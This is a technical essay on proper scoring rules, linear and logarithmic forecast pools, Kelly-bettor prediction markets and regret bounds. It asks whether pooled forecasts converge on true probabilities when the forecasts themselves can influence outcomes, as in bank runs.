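# Do Scored Forecasting Models Converge on the Truth When They Can Affect Outcomes?

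## Scoring rules, pooled forecasts and three ways to influence an outcome

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, and a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Meteorologists, tournament organisers and prediction markets use these scores to compare sources of forecasts. A pool combines the sources' forecasts into one probability, giving more weight to sources that have scored well, in the hope that the result will be close to the true probability. Much of the theory that supports this hope assumes that the forecast does not affect the event.

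The assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes is safe for rain. Suppose three models give a 60%, 70% and 90% chance of rain tomorrow. A "model" here is anything that issues probabilities, such as a statistical program, a human expert or a trader. If the models' weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pooled forecast is the weighted average, 69%. Once we know whether it rained, each model is scored and the weights shift a little.

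Suppose the same three models are now asked whether there will be a run on a certain bank next week, and a newspaper prints their pooled forecast of 69%. Depositors who read it have good reason to withdraw their money before the others do, and if enough of them try, the forecast causes the run. If the newspaper had printed 5%, most of them might have left their money in the bank. So it is no longer clear what "true probability" the pool was supposed to find.

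### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule scores a probability forecast so that reporting one's real belief maximises the expected score, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if only the honest report does so. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, and John McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the condition.

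Two strictly proper rules turn up constantly. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The quadratic score, equivalent to Brier's, is twice that probability minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% and wonders whether to exaggerate to 90%:

| Rule | Report | Score if it rains | Score if dry | Expected score at a 70% chance |
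|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Logarithmic | 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Quadratic | 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic | 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |

Exaggerating the chance of rain raises the score if it rains, but the expected loss from dry days outweighs the expected gain. Not every plausible scoring rule discourages exaggeration. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would score 0.3 + 0.4*p* on average by reporting *p*, and would do best to report 100%.

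(Higher scores are better throughout. Many recent papers use the opposite sign and treat the score as a penalty.)

What do the proper rules have in common? Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave a general answer, building on McCarthy and on Leonard Savage. For an event that either happens or does not, let S(*p*, *q*) be the expected score of the report *p* when the true probability is *q*. Apart from some technical conditions, the rule is strictly proper exactly when there is a strictly convex function G, that is, a curve that bends upwards everywhere, such that

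S(*p*, *q*) = G(*p*) + G′(*p*)(*q* − *p*).

Here G′(*p*) is the slope of the curve at *p*. Setting *p* = *q* removes the last term, so G(*q*) is the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is *q*.

A graph of G over the interval from 0 to 1 makes the theorem almost obvious. Reporting *p* selects the tangent to the curve at *p*, and the expected score is the height of that tangent at the true probability *q*. Tangents to a convex curve lie below it and touch it only at the point where they are drawn, so the expected score is highest when *p* = *q*. For the quadratic score, G(*q*) = *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The tangent at 0.9 has height 0.82 and slope 1.6, so its height at 0.7 is 0.82 − 0.32 = 0.50, the figure in the last row of the table. The argument assumes that *q* stays fixed as the forecaster considers different values of *p*, as it does when the forecast is about rain.

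The gap between curve and tangent is the loss in expected score from a wrong forecast. Under the quadratic score, it is the squared distance between the correct forecast and the reported one, 0.08 in the example. Under the logarithmic score, it is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum over the possible outcomes of the true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of true to reported probability. In the example this is 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154, again the difference between two rows of the table. Relative entropy is zero only for a correct forecast. It is not symmetric (reporting 70% when the truth is 90% loses 0.116), and it is infinite if the forecaster assigns zero probability to an event that has a positive probability.

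If one model in a pool is exactly right, every strictly proper rule will rank it first in the long run. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so which model is best can depend on the rule chosen. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%, one model always says 1% and another always says 20%. The quadratic score ranks the 1% model higher, with an expected excess loss (the loss beyond that of a perfect forecast) of 0.016 against 0.020. The logarithmic score ranks the 20% model higher, with 0.037 against 0.144, because it heavily penalises near-certainty when the rare event happens.

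Prediction markets can use the same scores. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes a design that Robin Hanson proposed in 2003 and that has become a de facto standard. A trader replaces the current market probability with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives a relative score, which is her forecast's score minus the score of the forecast she replaced. If she moves the market from 50% to 70% under the logarithmic score, she gains 0.336 if the event happens and loses 0.511 if it does not. Subtracting her predecessor's score does not change her best report, because she cannot affect that score.

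Ban adds the conditions that the trader must be risk-neutral and must ignore any later consequences of her announcement. The second condition can fail even when nobody can influence the event. In one of Ban's examples, an expert who will trade twice does better to conceal what she knows the first time. Otherwise, a public signal arriving between her trades could combine with her information to reveal the answer before she trades again.

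### Forecasts that stay correct once announced

Describing the bank run also requires a response function, *f*(*p*), which gives the true probability of the event once a forecast *p* is public. For rain, *f* is flat. When *f* is not flat, the forecast is performative, meaning that announcing it changes the probability of the event. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after it is announced, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*.

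Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, wrote down such a function for a bank run:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints 30%, the true probability becomes 24.6%, so the forecast is too high. If it prints 70%, the true probability becomes 71.8%, so the forecast is slightly too low. At 10%, 60% and 90%, the bracketed terms vanish and the forecast is exactly right. The same event therefore has three accurate forecasts, and a pool that "converges on the truth" might settle at a 10% or a 90% chance of a run.

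The worry with this function is that too many forecasts would be correct, whereas earlier writers worried that none might be. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can defeat itself. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, replied with a theorem from topology. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives the fullest recent account of their argument. Grunberg and Modigliani considered a commodity market in which suppliers base their price expectations partly on a published price forecast, so the eventual price is a function of the forecast. If that function is continuous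 and bounded, at least one possible forecast would come true if published.

For a single probability, the proof can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the announced probability *p*, the vertical axis is the resulting probability *f*(*p*), and the two are equal along the diagonal. The graph of *f* starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because no probability is less than 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because no probability exceeds 1. If *f* is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts over many outcomes.

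A public forecast can be correct even when it has a self-defeating tendency. For example, drivers might use a traffic forecast to avoid jams, so that a forecast of *p* makes the chance of a jam *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. A forecast of 80% lowers the chance to 32%, and a forecast of 0% leaves it at 80%, so both are badly wrong. A forecast of 50% is correct because it produces a chance of 50%.

The theorem requires the chance of the outcome to change continuously with the forecast. Suppose the chance of a jam is 80% unless the highway authority closes the road, and the authority closes it whenever the forecast reaches 50%. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a chance of 80%, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to a chance of zero. The curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no forecast matches the chance it produces. The combined reactions of a large crowd may well be smooth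 enough for the theorem to apply, but a single official who acts at a threshold creates a jump like this one.

When *f* is continuous, the result shows that a correct forecast exists but, as Perdomo notes, gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera adds that the 1954 requirements are stringent, since the forecaster must know the whole function, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied the question in a model of general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later claimed only that in most cases of self-defeating prediction at least one correct prediction conceptually exists.

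The number of fixed points depends on how people react. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a jam, from "trackers", who do the same as others, such as depositors in a bank run. If hermits dominate and *f* slopes downwards, it can cross the diagonal only once. If trackers dominate, it slopes upwards and may cross several times, as in the bank-run example. There is also only one fixed point if a change in the forecast never moves the true probability by more than some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. These conditions don't determine which forecast a score-seeking forecaster would choose. The tangent argument doesn't either, because it assumed a fixed *q*, and *q* now changes with *p*.

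### Three channels of influence

Forecasts can affect events by changing the behaviour of people who read them, but they can also do so by guiding a decision. A bank supervisor might use the models to estimate the probability of a run with and without a deposit guarantee. The estimates are 5% with the guarantee and 30% without it, so she issues the guarantee. The forecasts change the probability of a run through her decision, even if depositors never see them. Unlike in the newspaper case, one of the forecasts goes unscored, because nobody will ever observe what would have happened without the guarantee.

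A forecaster may also influence the event by means other than the forecast, which is outcome tampering. For example, a trader who has bet on a bank run and is also a large depositor can withdraw her deposit. This would work just as well if her forecast were secret, because the withdrawal itself harms the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the literature on scoring rules includes a few studies of agents who manipulate the world after making a prediction, though most of it assumes that forecasters can't influence outcomes.

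A model's weight in the pool limits these channels to different degrees. A model with a weight of 0.2 that raises its report from 50% to 90% lifts the pooled forecast by only 8 points, and if readers react smoothly, the effect on the event will also be modest. Where the forecast selects an action, those 8 points may or may not change the choice, depending on how close the pool already was to the decision-maker's threshold. A small weight does not prevent tampering, because a trader with a thousandth of the market's wealth may still hold a tenth of the bank's deposits.

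### What counts as success

A pool can "work" in at least three senses. It can score about as well as the best model in it, and suitable weighting rules keep any shortfall, called regret, small. Its forecasts can match the true probabilities. Or it can be calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen.

Even for rain, which forecasts cannot affect, a pool can be calibrated and score as well as its best model while being far from the true probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain alternates between 90% and 10% from day to day, and every model in the pool says 50% every day. The pool is calibrated, because it rains on half the days, and it scores as well as its best model, but it is wrong by 40 percentage points every day. Its average quadratic score is 0.50, while a forecaster who knew the pattern would expect 0.82. If all the models said 70% instead,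 the pool would still match its best model but would not be calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery describe what calibration leaves out as sharpness, the concentration of the forecast probabilities, and say forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

For rain, which forecasts don't affect, matching the true probabilities is the highest of these standards, and a pool that meets it should also meet the other two. The ranking is less clear when forecasts influence outcomes. Suppose that week after week, for one bank after another, the newspaper prints a 90% chance of a run, and the response function is the one given above. Runs follow about 90% of the time. The forecast is correct and calibrated, and a model that kept forecasting 10% will have scored very badly and lost its weight. But regret compares models on the outcomes that occurred, and those outcomes followed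 the announcement of 90%. If the newspaper had printed 10%, the chance of a run would have been 10%, and that model's forecast would have been correct.

A forecast that is accurate once announced can also score badly. Perdomo constructed a case in which a predictor passes every calibration test, yet its expected squared error is at least as large as any other predictor's would have been if that predictor's forecasts had been published instead. The simplest example is a fully self-fulfilling event, whose probability becomes whatever is forecast (*f*(*p*) = *p*). Every forecast is then correct once announced. A forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest possible in this example, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have been just as correct and had no error.

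## How scores shift weight between models

The simplest way to reward good forecasts multiplies a model's weight by the probability it gave to whatever happened, and divides by the probability the pool gave to it:

new weight = old weight × model's probability of the outcome ÷ pool's probability of the outcome.

The pool here is the weighted average from the previous section, known as a linear pool. Using a linear pool keeps the weights adding up to 1. A model gains weight if it gave the outcome a higher probability than the pool did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

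Suppose three models forecast the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Model A always assigns yes a probability of 90%, model B 60% and model C 30%. They start with equal weights, and the first three answers are yes, yes and no.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Pool's next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 60.0% |
| After yes | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 70.0% |
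| After yes | 0.643 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 77.1% |
| After no | 0.281 | 0.500 | 0.219 | 61.9% |

Model A leads after two rounds, but in the third it gives the actual outcome a probability of only 10%, compared with the pool's 22.9%, and loses more than half its weight. The order of the outcomes does not affect the final weights, which are proportional to the product of the probabilities each model gave the three outcomes. These products are 0.081 for A, 0.144 for B and 0.063 for C.

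### Bayes, exponential weights and betting

This rule is Bayes' law if each weight is the probability that its model is the correct one. Bayes' law multiplies that probability by the chance the model gave to the observed outcome, then divides by the overall chance of the outcome, which is the pooled forecast.

In learning theory, the same rule is a case of exponential weighting, which makes a model's weight proportional to its starting weight times *e*^(η × total score). The learning rate η sets how fast the weights change. With the logarithmic score and η = 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so each round multiplies the weight by the probability the model gave to the outcome.

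The third version is a betting market. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly criterion, which means they bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader who instead maximised expected profit would stake everything on any favourable bet, and one loss would ruin her. Over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than an otherwise identical trader who bets differently.

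To see what a Kelly bettor does, let a "yes" share pay $1 if the event happens and cost *m*, and let a "no" share pay $1 otherwise and cost 1 − *m*. One share of each costs $1 and always pays $1, so holding such pairs is the same as holding cash. Any bet therefore amounts to putting a fraction *a* of one's wealth into "yes" shares and the rest into "no" shares. Wealth grows by a factor of *a*/*m* if the event happens and (1 − *a*)/(1 − *m*) if it does not. For a trader who believes the probability is *q*, the expected logarithm of this factor is

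*q* log *a* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *a*),

plus terms that do not depend on *a*. But this is the expected logarithmic score of the report *a*, and since that score is proper, the best choice is *a* = *q*. A Kelly bettor divides her money in proportion to her beliefs, and her wealth grows by the probability she gave to the outcome divided by the market's price for it.

With total wealth scaled to 1, the traders together hold the sum of *wq*/*m* if the event happens, where *w* is each trader's wealth, *q* is her belief, and *m* is the market price. The auctioneer in this model makes no profit or loss, so this sum must still be 1, and *m* must equal the sum of *wq*. The market price is therefore the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs, and wealth moves between traders by the rule at the start of this section.

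We can treat each model in the example as a trader with $100. The price starts at 60 cents. If we count each pair of yes and no shares as cash, A stakes $75 on yes, C stakes $50 on no, and B doesn't bet because it agrees with the price. When the answer is yes, C's $50 goes to A. A, B and C then have $150, $100 and $50, in the same proportions as the weights in the second row of the table.

Taking logarithms of the update gives

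change in log wealth = log(trader's probability of the outcome) − log(price of the outcome).

This is a relative score, the trader's logarithmic score minus the pool's. (Some schemes that discourage misreporting also use relative scores.) The result assumes that traders take the price as given, ignoring both how their own bets move it and what it might reveal about other people's information. The first assumption is doubtful for a trader who holds half the money in the market.

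### How far the pool can fall behind

The update leads in a few lines to a bound on regret. Write L for the pool's total log loss, which is minus its total logarithmic score, and Lᵢ for model *i*'s. Over many rounds the updates multiply together, so

final weight of *i* = initial weight of *i* × *e*^(L − Lᵢ).

No weight can exceed 1. Taking logarithms,

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1 / initial weight of *i*).

In the example, model B has the smallest total loss, −ln 0.144, or 1.94. The pool gave the three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.229, for a total loss of 2.34. Its excess over B is 0.40, below the bound of ln 3 = 1.10. By the derivation, this excess equals the logarithm of the ratio of B's final weight to its initial weight, so the pool would have reached the bound only if B had ended up with all the weight. The pool had a smaller loss than A (2.51) and C (2.76).

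This argument requires no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. They may depend on one another, follow no probability law, or be chosen by an adversary who has read the forecasts and wants the pool to score badly. The bound therefore holds for the bank runs of the previous section as well as for rain, but in both cases it compares the models only on the outcomes that occurred. It doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities, which require further assumptions.

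The bound is small because it grows with the logarithm of the number of models. If a pool starts a thousand models with equal weights, its total score can fall at most 6.9 behind the best model's, which is less than 0.007 per question over a thousand questions. But the rule can never raise a weight of zero, whether the model started with that weight or fell to it by giving zero probability to an outcome that then happened.

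Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, raise two objections to weights based on past performance: the outcomes may not be known by the time someone needs the pooled forecast, and past success may not predict future success. The first is a real limit, because the rule can't shift weight until a question resolves. The second is weaker, because the bound compares the pool with a single model over its whole record, so it holds even if good models don't stay good. But the pool could still do much worse than someone who switched models at the right times.

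A pool that gives all its weight to the model with the best record so far can do worse than either model in it. Chen and Vaughan (2010) give a simple example in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*. Two models have losses of ½ and 0 in the first round, 0 and 1 in the second, 1 and 0 in the third, and so on, alternating. The model with the better record always has a loss of 1 in the next round, so the pool loses 1 in every round after the first, while each model loses only about half as much in total. Shifting the weights gradually avoids this problem.

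### Traders who partly trust the price

Many gamblers bet only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, usually because they consider full Kelly betting too volatile. Beygelzimer and colleagues justify it differently, by showing that it is equivalent to full Kelly betting with the belief λ*q* + (1 − λ)*m*, where *q* is the trader's own probability and *m* is the market price. The fraction λ therefore measures how much she trusts her own probability relative to the market's.

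The price remains a weighted average of the original beliefs, with weights proportional to wealth times λ. Suppose A in the example bets half the Kelly amount while B and C bet the full amount. The opening price is then 54% instead of 60%, and A bets as if she believed the probability was 72%. If the answer is yes, she ends with $133 instead of $150.

Caution also weakens the regret bound. The original argument applies to the compromise belief, so the market's log loss exceeds that of the compromise by at most ln(1/initial weight). Because the logarithm is concave, the compromise's loss is at most the weighted average of the trader's loss and the market's. Together, these bounds imply that the market's loss exceeds that of the trader's own forecasts by at most 1/λ times the original bound, or five times the original bound when λ = 0.2.

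Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated the slower learning. They gave 100 traders equal wealth and random beliefs between 0 and 1 about the probability of an event, then let them bet on it 150 times. The true probability was 50%. With full Kelly betting, the price closely tracked the observed frequency of the event, even though each trader's belief was fixed. After 15 rounds, the event had happened in 10, and the richest traders were those who put its probability near two thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who started by treating all probabilities as equally likely and saw the same 15 outcomes.

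With λ = 0.2, the price kept swinging after the observed frequency had settled. It closely followed a discounted frequency in which each round counts for 4% less than the one after it. The experimenters tuned this rate by hand. Wealth also stayed more evenly spread than under full Kelly betting. Discounting old rounds could be useful if the true chance drifts, since old evidence should then count for less, but in these simulations the chance was constant and the extra movement was noise.

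If all traders were rational and knew it, the price would contain at least as much information as any one trader had, so λ should be zero and nobody would have a reason to trade. People do trade, but most would do well to defer to the crowd. In one online contest, ProbabilitySports, the unweighted average forecast beat 99.7% of participants. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose that a trader treat herself and the market as two models in a private pool and let their scores set λ. If she starts at λ = 0.5, the regret bound for two models ensures that she never loses more than half her wealth, and that she always has at least half of what she would have had from full Kelly betting on her own beliefs.

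These results depend on how traders bet. A trader with excellent forecasts who doesn't follow the Kelly rule may lose her money to a Kelly bettor with a worse record, and the market's forecasts can then be much worse than hers. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore suggest that prediction markets offer Kelly betting as an explicit option.

### Vovk's aggregating algorithm

The logarithmic score is unusually convenient. For each possible outcome, the linear pool's log loss is exactly

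−ln(sum of weight × *e*^(−model's loss)).

The regret bound holds as long as the pool loses no more than this amount, whichever outcome occurs. Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm uses this fact to handle other scores. It computes the amount for each possible outcome, then searches for a forecast whose loss would not exceed that amount, whichever outcome occurs. After the outcome, it multiplies each model's weight by *e*^(−loss), using that model's own loss.

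Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, worked this out for the Brier loss, which is 1 minus the quadratic score of the previous section. In the first round of the example, the models' Brier losses are 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98 if the answer is yes, and 1.62, 0.72 and 0.18 if it is no. The targets are 0.365 for yes and 0.680 for no. The plain average, 60%, misses the second target because it would lose 0.72 on a no. The algorithm forecasts 57.9%, which would lose 0.355 on a yes and 0.670 on a no, so it meets both targets. After the answers yes, yes and no, the weights are 0.337, 0.455 and 0.208. The models rank the same as under the logarithmic score, but model A keeps more weight because the Brier loss penalizes its confident mistake less.

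For K models with equal initial weights, Vovk and Zhdanov proved that the algorithm's total Brier loss never exceeds the best model's by more than ln K. No other method can guarantee less. They also tested it on probabilities converted from the odds of eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four bookmakers for 10,087 tennis matches. The algorithm stayed close to whichever bookmaker was best so far, even though the leader kept changing and some bookmakers did poorly. The results looked the same when the weights stayed fixed during matches played at the same time, which partly answers Carvalho and Larson's worry about late outcomes.

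For a learning rate η, the target is −(1/η) times the logarithm of the sum of weight × *e*^(−η × loss). A loss is mixable if, for some η, there is always a forecast that meets all the targets. The excess is then at most (ln K)/η, however many rounds there are. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) also credits Vovk with the converse, that only mixable losses allow a bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

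The guarantees are weaker without mixability. Suppose a pool follows one model each round, chosen at random according to the weights, so that its expected loss is the weighted average of the models' losses. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard bound that Chen and Vaughan give for exponential weighting grows with the square root of the number of rounds. For three models over 1,000 rounds, it allows an excess of about 66, compared with 1.1 under the Brier bound. The excess per round still shrinks towards zero, but far more slowly.

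### Market scoring rules as learning algorithms

Robin Hanson's market scoring rule shifts influence differently, by paying each trader her score minus her predecessor's. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who moves an outcome's probability from *p* to *p*′ receives *b* ln(*p*′/*p*) if that outcome occurs, where *b* sets the size of the stakes. The intermediate scores cancel, so the organiser pays only the last trader's score minus the opening forecast's. If the opening forecast gives N outcomes equal probability, the organiser can lose at most *b* ln N, or about $69 for a yes-or-no question with *b* = $100.

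Chen and Vaughan showed that this market performs the same calculation as exponential weighting, but with outcomes in place of models. The market can equally well sell shares in each outcome, at a price proportional to *e*^(shares sold/*b*). Replacing "shares sold" with a model's total loss times a small negative constant turns the prices into exponential weights. Purchases of shares correspond to losses avoided. The organiser's loss, which is the payout on the winning shares minus the money collected, corresponds to the algorithm's regret. A cap on the organiser's loss therefore also caps regret, provided prices don't move too sharply with each trade. Markets built on other proper scores correspond to other learning algorithms. The quadratic version gives online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss.

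Chen and Vaughan suggest that the correspondence helps to explain why such markets forecast well in practice. It is weak evidence for that, because the regret in their theorem compares the organiser's prices with the best single outcome, measured by the trades that came in, and the theorem would hold just as well if those trades were uninformative. Unlike the Kelly result, the theorem doesn't show that the price will keep up with the best trader. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, point out a further difference. Each trader does best to report her own belief, so if traders learn nothing from one another, the final price reflects only the last trader's belief.

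### Averaging probabilities or averaging log odds

A logarithmic pool is an alternative to the linear pool. It averages the log odds of the forecasts, where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. For forecasts of 90%, 60% and 30% with equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives 64% and the linear pool gives 60%. The difference is larger when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. If one model forecasts 0.1% and another 50%, the linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%.

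Neyman and Roughgarden matched each proper score to a pool, using the convex curve G from the previous section. They average the slopes of G at the models' forecasts, and the pooled forecast is the one where G has that average slope. For the quadratic score, the slope is a linear function of the probability, so this gives the linear pool. For the logarithmic score, the slope is the log odds, so it gives the logarithmic pool.

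They justify the match by imagining a forecaster who knows nothing and hires the models. She receives the score of whatever she reports, and pays each model its score times its weight. If she reports the matching pool, her profit is the same whatever happens, and no other report guarantees her as much. With the quadratic score and the three forecasts above, reporting 60% earns her 0.68 on a yes, and she pays out 0.56. On a no, she earns 0.28 and pays out 0.16, so her profit is 0.12 either way.

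Kelly betting produces a linear pool even though it is closely tied to the logarithmic score. Its Bayesian reading assumes that one model is right but nobody knows which, so the overall probability is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. The logarithmic pool suits a different case, in which each model has part of the evidence. If one model gives 0.1% on strong evidence and the other gives 50% because it has none, the logarithmic pool's 3% is the more sensible summary.

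The matching pool also makes it possible to compete with the best fixed mixture of models, rather than only the best single model. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that the pool's score is a concave function of the weights, so gradient descent can learn them. When the score is bounded, as the quadratic score is, the total shortfall against the best fixed weights in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. This is a demanding standard, because a good mixture can score much better than any of its members.

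The method breaks down under the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe an adversary who waits until the pool gives some model at least half the weight. In a series of T rounds, that model then assigns a probability of *e*^(−T) to an outcome, the other model assigns 50%, and the outcome occurs. With T = 100, the logarithmic pool loses about 50 or more in that round. The other model loses 0.69 and is perfect from then on, so the pool never catches up. A linear pool with equal weights would have lost only 1.39, because the other model's 50% keeps the average probability from falling below 25%.

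To rule out such cases, Neyman and Roughgarden assume that every model is calibrated, so that events to which it gives a tiny probability really are rare. An adversary may still choose how the models' forecasts relate to one another. Under this assumption, their algorithm's expected shortfall against the best fixed weights grows no faster than √T log T. The result still holds with some miscalibration, as long as no model understates a probability by more than a constant factor. But unlike the more general Kelly bound, it depends on where the outcomes come from. If publishing the pooled forecast changes the chance of the event, models that were calibrated beforehand may become too miscalibrated for the guarantee to hold.

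## When the pooled forecast converges on the true probabilities

A pool with low regret can still be wrong, because regret compares its score only with those of its own members. To conclude that the pool's probabilities are accurate, we must also assume that each outcome has a true probability, given what people knew beforehand, and that some model in the pool forecasts that probability at least approximately. We also assume for now that nobody's forecasts or bets affect the outcomes, as with rain.

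Given these assumptions, convergence follows mostly from the regret bound for the basic weighting rule. If one model always gives the true probability, the pool's expected log loss in each round exceeds that model's by the relative entropy between the truth and the pooled forecast. The total excess is at most ln(1/w), where w is that model's initial weight. The relative entropies therefore have a finite expected sum even over infinitely many rounds, so the pooled forecast cannot keep differing from the true probability by a fixed amount.

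By Pinsker's inequality, the relative entropy for a yes-or-no question is at least twice the squared error. Suppose 100 models start with equal weights and one of them always gives the true probability, which can change from round to round. The pool's expected total relative entropy is then at most ln 100, or about 4.6, so its expected total squared error is at most about 2.3. The expected number of rounds in which the pooled forecast differs from the true probability by 10 percentage points or more is therefore at most about 230, however long the series.

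### A betting game with one accurate bettor

Badulina, Shatilovich and Zhitlukhin (2024), in *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets*, proved a version of this result for bettors who need not follow the Kelly rule. In each round of their game, each bettor divides some fraction of her wealth among the possible outcomes. All the bets go into a pot, which is shared among the people who bet on the outcome that occurs, in proportion to how much they bet on it. The market's forecast for an outcome is the fraction of the pot bet on it.

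Suppose Ann has $60 and Bea has $40, and each bets half. Ann puts $21 on yes and $9 on no, and Bea puts $10 on each. The pot is $50, of which $31 is on yes, so the market forecast is 62%. If the answer is yes, Ann collects 21/31 of the pot and finishes with $63.87, while Bea finishes with $36.13.

A strategy "survives" if the bettor's share of the total wealth almost surely stays above some positive level forever, whatever the other bettors do. A bettor's forecast is the way she divides her stake. Theorem 1 has two parts. First, a bettor survives if the squared errors of her forecasts have a finite sum. This condition is also necessary if she always stakes at least some fixed fraction of her wealth. Second, if the market contains a surviving bettor whose stake and forecasts all stay above some positive minimum, the market's squared errors also have a finite sum, so its error goes to zero.

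A finite sum is a strict requirement. Errors of 1/*t* in round *t* satisfy it, because their squares add up to about 1.64, but errors of 1/√*t* do not. A statistician who estimates a constant chance from its observed frequency makes errors of roughly the second size. Against someone who knew the chance from the start, her wealth would eventually shrink to nothing, though very slowly, because her total relative entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If she were the best forecaster in a market of Kelly bettors, the market's average error per round would still go to zero.

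The proof of Theorem 1 follows the logarithm of the accurate bettor's wealth. Write π for the true probabilities, *q* for her forecast, *m* for the market's forecast and ν for the fraction of her wealth that she stakes. When an outcome occurs, her wealth grows by a factor of

1 − ν + ν × (her probability of the outcome ÷ the market's).

The logarithm is concave, so the log of this factor is at least ν times the log of the ratio in brackets. Averaging over the outcomes gives

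expected change in log wealth ≥ ν × [D(π, *m*) − D(π, *q*)],

where D is the relative entropy of a forecast from the truth. She gains from the market's errors and loses from her own.

Let Z be her log wealth plus the running total of her own losses, ν × D(π, *q*). The expected change in Z is at least ν × D(π, *m*), which is never negative, so Z is a submartingale, a process whose expected next value is never below its present value. Z also has an upper bound. With total wealth scaled to 1, her log wealth cannot exceed zero, and the running total stays finite because her squared errors have a finite sum. A submartingale with an upper bound converges almost surely to a finite limit. Her log wealth therefore also converges to a finite number, so her wealth does not go to zero.

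That proves the first part. For the second, since Z converges, its expected increases must also have a finite sum. Each increase is at least ν × D(π, *m*). As long as ν stays above some positive minimum, this is at least a constant times the market's squared error, so the squared errors have a finite sum too. In money terms, each mispricing shifts wealth towards the accurate bettor on average, after allowing for her own errors, and the total wealth is limited.

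Theorem 1 does not determine who else keeps any money. For example, a bettor with bad forecasts keeps hers if she has stopped betting. Theorem 2 covers a stationary world, in which a random state evolves by unchanging rules and long-run averages are the same in every history. If each bettor's stake and forecast depend only on the current state and stay above some minimum, and one bettor is always exactly right, then anyone whose forecasts are wrong with positive probability almost surely loses all her wealth in the limit.

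Bettors can go on losing wealth once the price is right, even though no bet then has an expected loss. Suppose the true chance is 70%, the price is 70 cents, and a bettor stakes everything, 60% on yes and 40% on no. Her wealth is multiplied by 0.857 with probability 0.7 and by 1.333 with probability 0.3. The expected factor is 1, but its expected logarithm is −0.0216, so her wealth will almost certainly shrink over many such rounds.

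The strongest assumption by far is that one of the bettors is accurate. Badulina and colleagues show that the market extracts the correct forecasts without anyone knowing whose they are, but they state explicitly that they don't show it forecasting better than all its members. The accurate bettor must start with some money, always stake at least a minimum fraction of it, and bet on every outcome. The true probability of every outcome must also stay above a fixed minimum, which excludes events that become ever rarer. Wealth only moves between bettors, so nobody spends winnings, pays fees or brings in new money. However, Theorem 1 doesn't restrict how the other bettors behave, and it doesn't require stationarity.

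Blackwell and Dubins (1962), in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, proved a related theorem about a single Bayesian. If she gives positive probability to every event that really has positive probability, her forecasts converge on the true probabilities for the whole future, not only for the next round. A Bayesian pool that contains a correct model meets this condition, because it gives every event at least that model's starting weight times the event's true probability. Two such pools with different starting weights therefore end up agreeing.

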